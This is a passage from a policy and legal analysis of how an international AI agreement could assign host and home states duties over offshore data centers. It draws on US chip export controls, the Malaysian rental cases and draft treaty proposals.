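The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, support the view that home states may regulate their companies' conduct abroad but do not have to. According to the official commentary, human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what companies based in their territory do abroad nor prohibits them from doing so. One good reason for this view is that host states may resent foreign rules for local subsidiaries, as in the Fruehauf dispute over truck trailers for China. The Chemical Weapons Convention's compromise over companies abroad also suggests that governments accept such duties only when they choose to.

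The opposing view is that home states must regulate companies they can control. In 2017, the UN committee that monitors the treaty on economic and social rights took the position that states must prevent abuses abroad by businesses they can control, especially where local courts offer victims no real remedy. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also moved in this direction. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* notes that this court set out states' duties to regulate companies in more detail than the ICJ, including a duty to pass laws requiring companies to examine the effects of their business.

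The Srebrenica case is probably the best precedent for a duty that extends abroad. Bosnian Serb forces carried out the killings in Bosnia, and Serbia did not have effective control over the killings. But the ICJ found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide because it had great influence over those forces and did nothing. How much a state must do depends partly on its capacity to influence the people involved. By that measure, the United States would owe a good deal of care over Amazon's or Microsoft's subsidiaries. The Court warned, however, that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting a rule for every duty of prevention.

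The ICJ did not settle the dispute in 2025. It quoted its older rule from *Pulp Mills*, which covers activities in a state's territory "or in any area under its jurisdiction". That wording refers to places, and a data center in Johor is in Malaysian territory. But the Court also referred to operators under a state's jurisdiction or control, which could include a company directed from Seattle. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* points to a similar phrase elsewhere in the opinion, "non-State actors within their jurisdiction or effective control". The Court said that each human rights treaty determines when a state has jurisdiction abroad, and it declined to go further.

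The safer view of the general law today is that home states may regulate their companies' conduct abroad but are not required to. This view is less convincing when the parent company makes the important decisions at home. If engineers in Seattle approve a tenant and manage its machines, they are acting on American territory, and the United States can't dismiss their work as foreign conduct.

### Who carried out a forbidden run in Johor

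Case B involves a US-run site in Johor with a tenant from a third state. Suppose the United States and Malaysia have joined an AI agreement that requires members to take the necessary measures to prevent training runs above a certain size under their "jurisdiction or control". The agreement doesn't mention companies abroad. The tenant rents 30,000 chips through the operator's Malaysian subsidiary and finishes a forbidden run in three months. The parent company's billing system in Seattle records the usage, but neither government requires cloud companies to report large jobs, so neither government notices the run. Japan, another member, brings a claim against both states.

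On these facts, the run is not an act of the United States or Malaysia. The companies were doing ordinary business, and neither government told them what to do. American chip licences and data orders give Washington general influence over the operator, but *Nicaragua* requires control of the particular operation. Other facts could change the result:

| Change in the facts | Likely result |
|---|---|
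| The tenant is a defence ministry's own laboratory | The run is an act of the tenant's home state |
| US officials tell the operator to keep the tenant so that they can watch it | The operator's continued hosting is probably an act of the United States |
| Malaysia takes over the finished model and publicly endorses the run | Malaysia may have adopted the run as its own |

The example of the watched tenant is realistic, since American intelligence officials reportedly persuaded the Dutch not to arrest A. Q. Khan so that they could keep watching him. If the tenant were a government laboratory and the United States knew what the laboratory was doing, Japan could also argue that the United States had helped another state break its obligations, which is a separate wrong under the Commission's articles.

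### What the two states should have done

Malaysia's duty is clear because the site is on its territory. It could have required large data centers to register and report their biggest jobs, and its power company could see that the site was running near full load. If it did none of this, it probably broke the agreement. Malaysia might reply that it lacked the expertise to tell a training run from other work, but that would be a weak excuse from a government that had attracted a large data center industry and never asked the operators for reports.

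If home states must regulate their companies' foreign subsidiaries, the United States also failed in that duty. It had power over the parent company, and the information already existed in Seattle. A law requiring the company to report any customer that used more than a set amount of computing would have been cheap, and the ICJ expects states to use readily available means. The United States could not defend itself by arguing that the tenant would have rented chips elsewhere, because in the Srebrenica case the Court considered it irrelevant whether Serbia's best efforts would have prevented the genocide.

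If home states are permitted but not required to regulate their companies' conduct abroad, the United States was free to do nothing about the Malaysian subsidiary. Japan would then have to base its case on what happened in the United States. If the subsidiary's own staff in Johor had signed up the tenant and run the machines, and the Seattle headquarters had only received the accounts, that case would be weak. If the Seattle headquarters had approved the contract and assigned the chips, Japan could argue that the United States had failed to regulate conduct on its own soil. The result could therefore depend on how the company divided its work, which it can change whenever it likes.

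### Proving it

Japan would have to prove its case against each state. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ confirmed that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, even under a precautionary approach. The court also expected the other side to cooperate by providing evidence it holds. Japan would need that cooperation because the best evidence is in the operator's logs.

Japan could show from public statutes that neither country had a reporting law. It would not have to prove that American officials knew about the run if it could show that they should have known. The billing records would help, but the United States might refuse to produce them, citing trade secrets or national security. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it.

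The same case gives Japan some help against Malaysia. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors, and Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory. The Court did not assume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were in its waters, but it let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence. Japan could similarly use electricity records, chip deliveries and satellite images of the cooling equipment in Johor. Such evidence would be much less useful against the United States, which allegedly failed to look at a company's records.

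### What Japan could get

Japan would not need to show that the model had harmed anyone. The ICJ explained in 2025 that, under the general law, a state is responsible once it has broken a duty, and damage matters only for reparation. The seabed rules are narrower, since a sponsoring state is liable under the convention only if there is damage.

If the run were still going, both states would have to end their breaches. Malaysia could order the site to disconnect the tenant. The United States could order the parent company to disconnect it, but might first need a new law. Stopping the run would be the most valuable remedy, but a final judgment would probably come too late. Argentina brought the *Pulp Mills* case in May 2006 and got its judgment in April 2010. The Court can order temporary measures within weeks, but Japan would have to learn of the run in time to ask for them.

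Deleting the weights would be the obvious way to restore the situation before the run. Malaysia or the United States could have the operator delete any copies it held, but neither could reach a copy the tenant had taken home. Japan could still ask for guarantees that the breach would not happen again, such as a reporting law in both countries. These guarantees may be the most useful remedy Japan could win, and they would probably be available even if it had suffered no damage, because all members of such an agreement would share an interest in compliance.

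Compensation would be much harder to get. Suppose criminals later used the model to shut down Japanese hospitals. Japan would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between each government's failure and the damage. The tenant chose to train the model and the criminals chose to attack, and either government could argue that the tenant would have found other chips. Other causes do not excuse a state, but a court cannot presume the causal link. The ICJ awarded Bosnia no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have stopped it.

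Malaysia has the clearer duty and would probably face the stronger claim, although the American company earned the profits and held the records. If both governments had done everything reasonable and the tenant had still hidden its run, neither government would owe anything. The hospitals' only remedy would then be to sue the tenant, the operator or the criminals in national courts.

Japan would also need a court that could hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. Unless the AI agreement sent disputes to a court or arbitrators, Japan's claim against the United States would probably remain a diplomatic complaint.

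## Moving computation abroad to avoid inspection

A company that plans a forbidden training run can look for a place where no state with power over the site has a duty to use that power, or where officials would not notice the run. It has four main ways to do this, and it can combine them.

| Where the computing goes | Authority lost | Authority that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A host state outside the agreement | The host's duty to admit inspectors | The home state's orders to the operator, US chip rules, and the tenant's home state's power over its own people |
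| A member state with no capable regulator | None in law, but the host may not know what to look for | Inspectors' right of entry, the home state's orders, and US chip rules |
| A foreign subsidiary or a locally owned operator | The home state's direct claim over the operator, though it can still order a subsidiary's parent | The host's full authority and US chip rules |
| Rented chips in another country | The licence check at the border, because no chip crosses one | The host's power of entry, orders to the operator from its home state, and the tenant's home state's power over its own people |

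A tenant that rented from a locally owned operator in a non-member state would combine three of these moves. The United States could still restrict the supply of American chips to the site, and the tenant's own government could punish staff who ran the job from home. But no outside government could send an inspector or order the operator to hand over its logs. If the servers were also in a data embassy, even the host country's police might have to stay out.

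### Why renting escaped export controls

The best available evidence of how companies respond comes from US export controls. Chinese AI companies have had a strong reason to look for computing abroad since 2022, when the United States barred direct sales of advanced chips to them.

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that one party sends to another. A cloud customer receives only the use of a machine, which stays where it is. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing was outside its rules because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology", as quoted in the law firm WilmerHale's analysis, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Cloud companies had built their compliance systems on the same understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell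 & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

In October 2023 BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from using chips in third countries by requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not say whether a data center in Johor that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese customer had bought them "for" that customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of the most advanced American chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

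The rentals themselves are fairly well documented. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, collects the main examples:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to the Wall Street Journal.
- Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.
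- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

In May 2026, Tan called such rentals perfectly legal. He also noted that Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips in data centers inside the United States, since a sale to a company operating there is not an export. BIS could have attached conditions on rental to its licences for chips going abroad, but by his account it had not.

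### Companies with Chinese parents

A Chinese company could also try to buy chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The 2023 rule's license requirement covered such purchases, but in January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing rule that the Trump administration later declined to enforce. Exporters wondered whether the 2023 requirement still applied to those chips.

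On 31 May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), such as China. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance only clarified rules in place since 2023. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance did not require existing data center operators to stop using or servicing their chips.

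A subsidiary registered in Johor is legally Malaysian, but BIS looks at where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS can do this because it claims jurisdiction over the chips themselves, so the buyer's nationality matters only as a condition of the licence. The guidance covered who could receive chips but did not settle the question of rental.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS addressed rental in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to companies from the listed states. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of chips' computing power. That equals 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or four racks of its much newer GB300s,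 according to National Law Review. BIS counts data centers that share workloads as one.

The rule also covers chips that operators installed long ago. If a data center starts using them for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, which needs permission. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects a chip seller to collect records showing how the data center screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data center can't or won't supply the information, the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

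Suppose the tenant in Case B, the American-run site in Johor, belonged to a Chinese company and wanted 30,000 H100s. That is about 40 times the threshold, so the operator would need a licence. The tenant could stay below the threshold only by spreading the job over about 40 sites, which would count as linked if they worked together on one model. It could hide its ownership behind shell companies, but that would work only if the operator missed or ignored the connection.

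The rule would not apply if the same tenant came from India or France, unless it was working for a company from a listed state. The BIS rule depends on who benefits from the computing, while an AI agreement would mainly restrict what the tenant trains. The rule also would not cover an American company that trained a model forbidden by the agreement in Johor for its own use, and it does not cover data centers in the United States.

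BIS may not have had the power to make the whole rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered a Chinese company that remotely used more than half of a data center's computing, and it has invited companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Some of the rentals that Tan called legal may therefore have been unlawful under BIS's current reading, though no court has tested that reading in any well-known case.

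### The Remote Access Security Act

The 2018 export control statute lets the Commerce Department regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill in the US Congress that BIS supported, would add "remote access" to that list throughout the statute and let the department license it and punish violations. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

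The Act would settle the doubt about the November rule. In Tan's reading, it would also let BIS control rentals from American data centers, because the definition does not require the chip to have left the United States. It applies to any foreign person, not only those from listed countries, so a future administration that found a serious risk could use it against a French or Indian tenant that broke an AI agreement. The Act would not itself forbid any rental, and it would not help against an American tenant.

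The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. As of mid-November, it had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as they did after an earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024.

Another bill, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, may overtake it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that under this bill China could never buy the most advanced chips or use them remotely. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

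### Malaysia's boom

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government has approved 117 data centers, of which 55 were operating in November 2026 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*, 2026). Together, the 117 could draw up to 23,500 megawatts, nearly five times as much as the planned Abu Dhabi campus. About 60% of the 117 are in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

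Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of this computing Chinese companies use. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites industry and government sources who said ByteDance leases about 90% of Johor's computing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with what a source familiar with DayOne, a large Singapore-based operator, told the same newspaper. The source said ByteDance's TikTok accounted for less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and ran ordinary processors there, not AI chips, and that four of DayOne's five largest customers were not Asian. Both accounts come from unnamed people, and DayOne has an interest in looking less exposed to China.

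### What the cases in Malaysia prove

The most serious allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix. Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. YTL rejected the newspaper's claim that it had helped transfer American chips to China, saying it only provided space and power to several global customers, in line with local and US rules.

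If the chips stayed in Johor and Alibaba used them remotely, this was a kind of rental that many lawyers thought lawful, but if Megaspeed sent chips to China, it was smuggling. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating the company over the alleged smuggling. The New York Times reported that Commerce Department agents had spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that it went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

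On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, three of them under Malaysia. It cited a "significant risk" that those three were involved in diverting advanced hardware. A listing has severe commercial effects, but it is a judgment about risk and does not prove a crime. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government was still checking the facts about Speedmatrix and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

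There is firm evidence that Chinese companies rented American chips in Southeast Asia on a large scale. The claims that they did so through Speedmatrix, and that someone shipped chips on from Malaysia to China, remain allegations.

### Malaysia's rules

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips. The rule, aimed at smuggling, gave the authorities a reason to check chips that left the country or passed through it, but it did not require a permit for a chip that stayed in Johor and was used remotely by a customer in Shanghai. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that included promises to cooperate on export controls.

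In November 2026, Johari went further and told data center operators that they had to follow US rules, and that those unwilling to comply "should not operate in Malaysia". His ministry had the national investment agency tell operators not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies. Host states rarely tell companies on their territory to obey another state's law, and European governments have spent years trying to do the opposite. But Malaysia has little choice if it wants the chips. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

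Johari acknowledged in late November that the ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst at MBSB Research found this understandable, since nobody had required operators to disclose their customers and most had promised them confidentiality. A *colocation* company, which rents out space and power for other firms' machines, may not know who ultimately uses those machines. Lee Ting Han, who is responsible for investment in the Johor state government, also did not know how much of the state's data center capacity was rented by companies barred by Washington.

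Malaysia's Digital Ministry plans to close part of this gap with a data center bill, which it expects to put before parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. Data centers would have to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import, and the ministry also wants to collect customer information continuously. The chip disclosures would cover only processors under US export controls, so a site that ran on Chinese chips would not have to report them. This limit makes sense for avoiding trouble with the United States, but it would leave a gap in any system for checking compliance with an AI agreement.

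The United States may soon know more about some Johor sites than Malaysia does. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts recipients with American headquarters or parents, but only if the supplier reports every month who received the chips, how many they received and which models. In Case B, the US government would therefore have a fairly good count of the machines before any inspector arrived, but no record of what they computed.

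### How strong the incentive is

Chinese companies rented computing abroad because they could not buy the chips at home. A company that could not lawfully train a model at home would have a similar reason to leave. But Beijing had no reason to stop its companies from renting in Johor, since the rules they were avoiding were American. If China belonged to an AI agreement, it would have a duty to stop its companies from breaking the agreement, at home and perhaps abroad. The experience with export controls therefore probably overstates how readily tenants from member states would move computation abroad, unless their own governments quietly approved. It is a fair guide to what tenants from states outside the agreement would do.

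A little evidence suggests that some companies choose a location to avoid being watched. Tan thinks Chinese firms mostly rent in third countries rather than in the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. This is his inference, and he says information about rentals inside the United States is much more limited.

Most of Malaysia's data center growth has ordinary causes. American cloud companies, which faced no chip ban, have committed more than $21 billion to AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect more investment from companies that face restrictions on building in the United States. Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of planned projects. Price also matters. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that operators lock in the price by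 reserving far more power than they need, sometimes with half of it meant for Chinese clients.

A company can't move a large site quickly. More than half of Malaysia's approved data centers were not yet running in November, and a builder needs a grid connection and lenders long before any chips arrive. Lenders reacted to the US rule within weeks. DayOne paused its plan to go public, and AirTrunk, another operator, postponed raising $1.5 billion. The former project manager thought that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might never be built, while Lee did not expect widespread cancellations. If lenders would be equally wary of a site that an AI agreement might close, a large data center meant to evade inspection would be hard to finance.

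Renting capacity abroad is quicker than building it, because a tenant can simply open an account and copy its data there. But a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips at once, and customers have often reserved large clusters for five to seven years. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adjust an existing frontier model but, in Tan's view, far too few to train a new one. Tencent's 15,000 are a more serious amount. A tenant trying to move a large run at short notice would therefore have trouble finding room, while one that had signed a lease years earlier could switch its machines from permitted work to a forbidden run in a day.

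### Whether concentration limits the problem

The debate over offshoring has so far been about China's access to chips, but both sides' reasoning also applies to an AI agreement. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Tan says a renter could get around even a good rule by splitting its work among several clusters, hiding behind shell companies and masking its location online. He also doubts that BIS has enough staff to check, because hardware controls already stretch them, and expects cloud companies to do most of the vetting at their own expense.

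The case for optimism is that American operators and American-designed chips dominate the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues surveyed. A government that can give orders to a few cloud companies and to Nvidia can therefore track computing almost anywhere. Nvidia has already announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Kenanga's analysts expect the new rules to favor American customers and operators without links to China, which would concentrate the market further.

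The optimists are probably right about the next few years, at least for the largest runs. But this concentration gives power mainly to the United States, so it would help an agreement only while Washington was a member and wanted to enforce it against American companies and friendly countries. American chip policy has been inconsistent. Licensing records released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Meanwhile, Congress was preparing to ban sales of the most advanced chips.

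The concentration could also weaken. Tan warns that heavy compliance demands may push foreign data centers towards Chinese chips, whose suppliers ask fewer questions. For now Chinese suppliers have too few chips to export. If that changed, a locally owned site like Case C could run entirely on Chinese hardware, and the United States would lose its only remaining claim over the site. China would then be the only foreign state with any control over the site's chip supply.

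## How an AI agreement could divide duties between host and home states

Researchers have written the most detailed plans for dividing these duties, because official talks are still at an early stage. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed a way for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. This warning system was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. A treaty with inspections is much further off.

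### What draft treaties require for clusters abroad

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. They would have to report runs above 10²² FLOP for approval and monitoring, and keep every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at a declared site. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these limits. The limits are strict, because the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the permitted maximum to train its V3 model.

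The draft uses "jurisdiction" to set members' duties but does not include it among the 20 terms it defines. Members would have to prevent forbidden work "within their borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders. The training ban covers "any entity within its jurisdiction", and the rule on clusters covers those "within their jurisdiction". In Case A, the US-run site in Abu Dhabi, the United States could argue that the subsidiary is Emirati, and the UAE could argue that the parent is American. Each could then leave the cluster off the register that members have to update every 90 days.

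Scher and colleagues are clearer about inspections. If the coalition's Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours, so the UAE would have to grant it in Case A. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China and could approve inspections only by consensus, so Washington could veto an inspection of an American company's site in any country. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory. Malaysia already has 55 data centers in operation, and inspections of American-run sites in Johor would count towards its 20.

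*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same wording on jurisdiction. But it lets a majority of a 15-member council approve a challenge inspection, so no single home state could veto an inspection of its companies.

The MIRI draft has a better rule for research. It bars members from funding, hosting or supervising prohibited research, and its notes give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to prevent the part within its power. If this rule applied to training, it would also bind the tenant's home state in Case B, the US-run site in Johor.

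Borrowing from older treaties does not settle whether the host or home state is responsible for a cluster. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty assigns duties by activity and the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly by place, so they can make different states responsible for the same cluster.

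### Certified countries and cloud companies as record-keepers

Other proposals rely on trade or on the cloud companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or AI projects. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export chips to them. Malaysia would then have a strong commercial reason to supervise every data center in the country. The United States would have less reason to help unless its own certificate also depended on what American companies did in Johor.

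*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes legally requiring companies that supply computing to keep records on their customers, check what they are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Providers mostly already have the data to work out whether a large job is training a model and how much computing it has used. They can't currently verify finer details, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. The proposal also covers companies that train models on their own machines, where there is no customer for the CLOUD Act to apply to.

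The main example in *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, was an executive order by President Biden that would have required American providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The paper had warned that many governments would need to adopt such a scheme, because AI work could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight.

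Inspectors would need help from several states whichever proposal governments chose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. The chip designer's home state has the most influence over built-in features. The host state has to let someone into the data centre to attach a monitoring device, and the most useful whistleblower may be an engineer in the operator's home state.

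### The host state alone

An agreement could make one state responsible for each site, or make two states fully responsible for it. The simplest option is to choose the host. In this model clause and the ones that follow, a "covered cluster" is one above the agreed size:

> Each party shall declare every covered cluster on its territory, whoever owns, runs or rents it, and admit inspectors to it. Each party shall require the operator to keep usage records there and shall stop any forbidden run.

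An agreement could make the host state responsible for providing access to a data center, since only the host can lawfully open the building. Members would not have to argue about who "controls" a site, and a company could not move the duty to another state by registering a subsidiary or selling shares. Urenco's partners have run enrichment plants in several countries on this basis for decades.

The main objection is that a host may not know what is happening inside a data center, as Malaysia's trade ministry admitted about its operators' Chinese customers. The clause partly addresses this by keeping the records in the country, much as France requires its qualified cloud providers to keep their logs in the EU. The host could hire people who understand the records or let the inspectorate's experts read them. That would help a government that lacked expertise, but it would do little if the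 government preferred not to look because it wanted the investment. Other members would then need evidence from another source.

A host state that intervened might face a large claim for damages. *Navigating Cross-border Disputes In The AI Industrial Revolution* (Turner, 2026) reports that the Chinese owner of a Dutch semiconductor manufacturer has started an arbitration against the Netherlands under an investment treaty. The owner is seeking up to $8 billion after the Dutch government intervened on national security grounds. An operator or tenant might bring a similar claim against Malaysia for stopping a training run. Members of an AI agreement could agree that their investors may not claim compensation for a lawful stop order, although investors from non-member states could still sue.

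### The home state alone

An agreement could instead follow the operator:

> Each party shall declare every covered cluster that its companies, or companies they effectively control, run anywhere. It shall produce the clusters' usage records and stop any forbidden run. It shall not allow such a cluster to open abroad until the host state has consented to inspections.

This clause gives the duty to the operator's home state, whose government can give orders to the people who run the machines and hold the logs. A few governments could cover a large share of the world's computing. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* calls operators "jurisdictional hooks" for their home states. Of the investment linked to American or Chinese operators, American companies accounted for all of it in 26 of the countries surveyed, and Chinese companies for all of it in eight. The home state's duty would apply even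 if the host left the agreement or never joined it.

The United States would be responsible for inspectors' access to a site in Abu Dhabi, although only the UAE can let them in. The last part of the clause addresses this problem by requiring Washington to get the UAE's consent to inspections before the site opens, much as it got consent from the countries that hosted its missiles in Western Europe. The UAE could still withdraw its consent later, so the agreement should also require the home state to make its company suspend large training jobs until inspectors can return.

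The home state would also need a clear law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 ended within weeks through informal negotiations. They cite legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. If Washington lifted a stop order in Abu Dhabi the same way, other members could not tell whether the company had fixed the problem or just negotiated well. Congress should therefore require the government to publish its reasons for issuing or lifting a stop order.

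### The state that licenses the chips

In Case C, a locally owned site runs on US-designed chips, and the United States has no operator to give orders to. A clause on chip exports would give it a role there:

> A party that licenses exports of AI chips shall require each recipient to report where the chips are and how it uses them, and to admit inspectors if the host state consents. The party shall stop supplying any recipient that does not comply.

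The argument for this clause is that very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A state that controls exports from one of these companies can set conditions for buyers almost anywhere, including in countries outside the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, which uses the same leverage, members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and would normally refuse to sell any to non-members.

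But refusing further shipments can't stop a run on chips already delivered. The MIRI draft allows for features built into chips that would let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely if inspectors could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues expect robust versions to take another two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then fit them to existing chips in one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. These features would make it technically possible to stop a run, but they would worsen a political dispute, since European governments already object to an American "kill switch" over their cloud services. Requiring both the supplying state and the host to approve a shutdown would reassure the host, but would also let it protect a forbidden run by withholding approval.

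The clause is also a weak basis for responsibility. If G42 refused to report on its chips, the United States could fully meet its duty by cutting off supply, even though the chips G42 already had could keep running. A chip clause could supplement the other clauses. It should cover every supplying state, including China, because buyers could otherwise switch to Chinese chips once enough are available.

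### Full duties on both states

The fourth option adapts the rule for abandoned chemical weapons, under which China and Japan each have a full duty to destroy what Japan's army left behind:

> The host state and the operator's home state shall each ensure that a covered cluster is declared and inspected, that its records are produced, and that any forbidden run stops. One state's failure does not excuse the other. A state is not in breach if it used all its powers, asked the other state for help in time and reported any refusal.

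As with the shells in China, neither state could use the other's role as an excuse. Inspectors would also get evidence from two governments. If the Emirati power company's figures showed a site running near full load while the American company's billing records showed little activity, someone would have to explain the difference.

Critics could object that governments sharing a duty tend to wait for each other, as China and Japan have done, and that the clause would blame states for not doing things they cannot do. The clause's last sentence addresses the second objection by bringing the duty close to due diligence, but with a list of steps that other members can check. The requirement to report a refusal is probably the most useful step because it gives each government a reason to expose the other, though it would not help if both wanted the run to go ahead.

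The waiting problem calls for very short deadlines. A tenant in Johor running 30,000 H100s at half their rated speed would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours, which is less time than the draft gives a host to admit inspectors. For a run that size, the home state's power to make the operator stop the job would matter more than the host's power to admit inspectors. Both states should therefore have to order the operator, within an hour or so of a credible warning, to preserve its logs, and the home state should be ready to suspend the job the same day.

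### The three cases compared

The table assumes that every state has joined the agreement unless the table says otherwise, and that members have passed the laws they need. Cases A and B produce the same results, with the UAE as host in A and Malaysia in B. In Case C the host is also the operator's home state, so three of the four clauses have the same effect.

| Site | Clause | Who declares | Who admits inspectors | Who supplies logs | Who can stop a run | Who is in breach if access fails |
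|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| A and B | Home | US | Host, as it agreed with the US | US | US | US |
| A and B | Chip | Recipient, to the US | Recipient, if host consents | Recipient | Nobody quickly | No state, if the US stops supply |
| A and B | Both | Host and US | Host | Host and US | Host or US | Both, except a state that did all it could |
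| C | Host, home or both | Host | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| C | Chip | Recipient, to the US | Recipient, if host consents | Recipient | Nobody quickly | No state, if the US stops supply |
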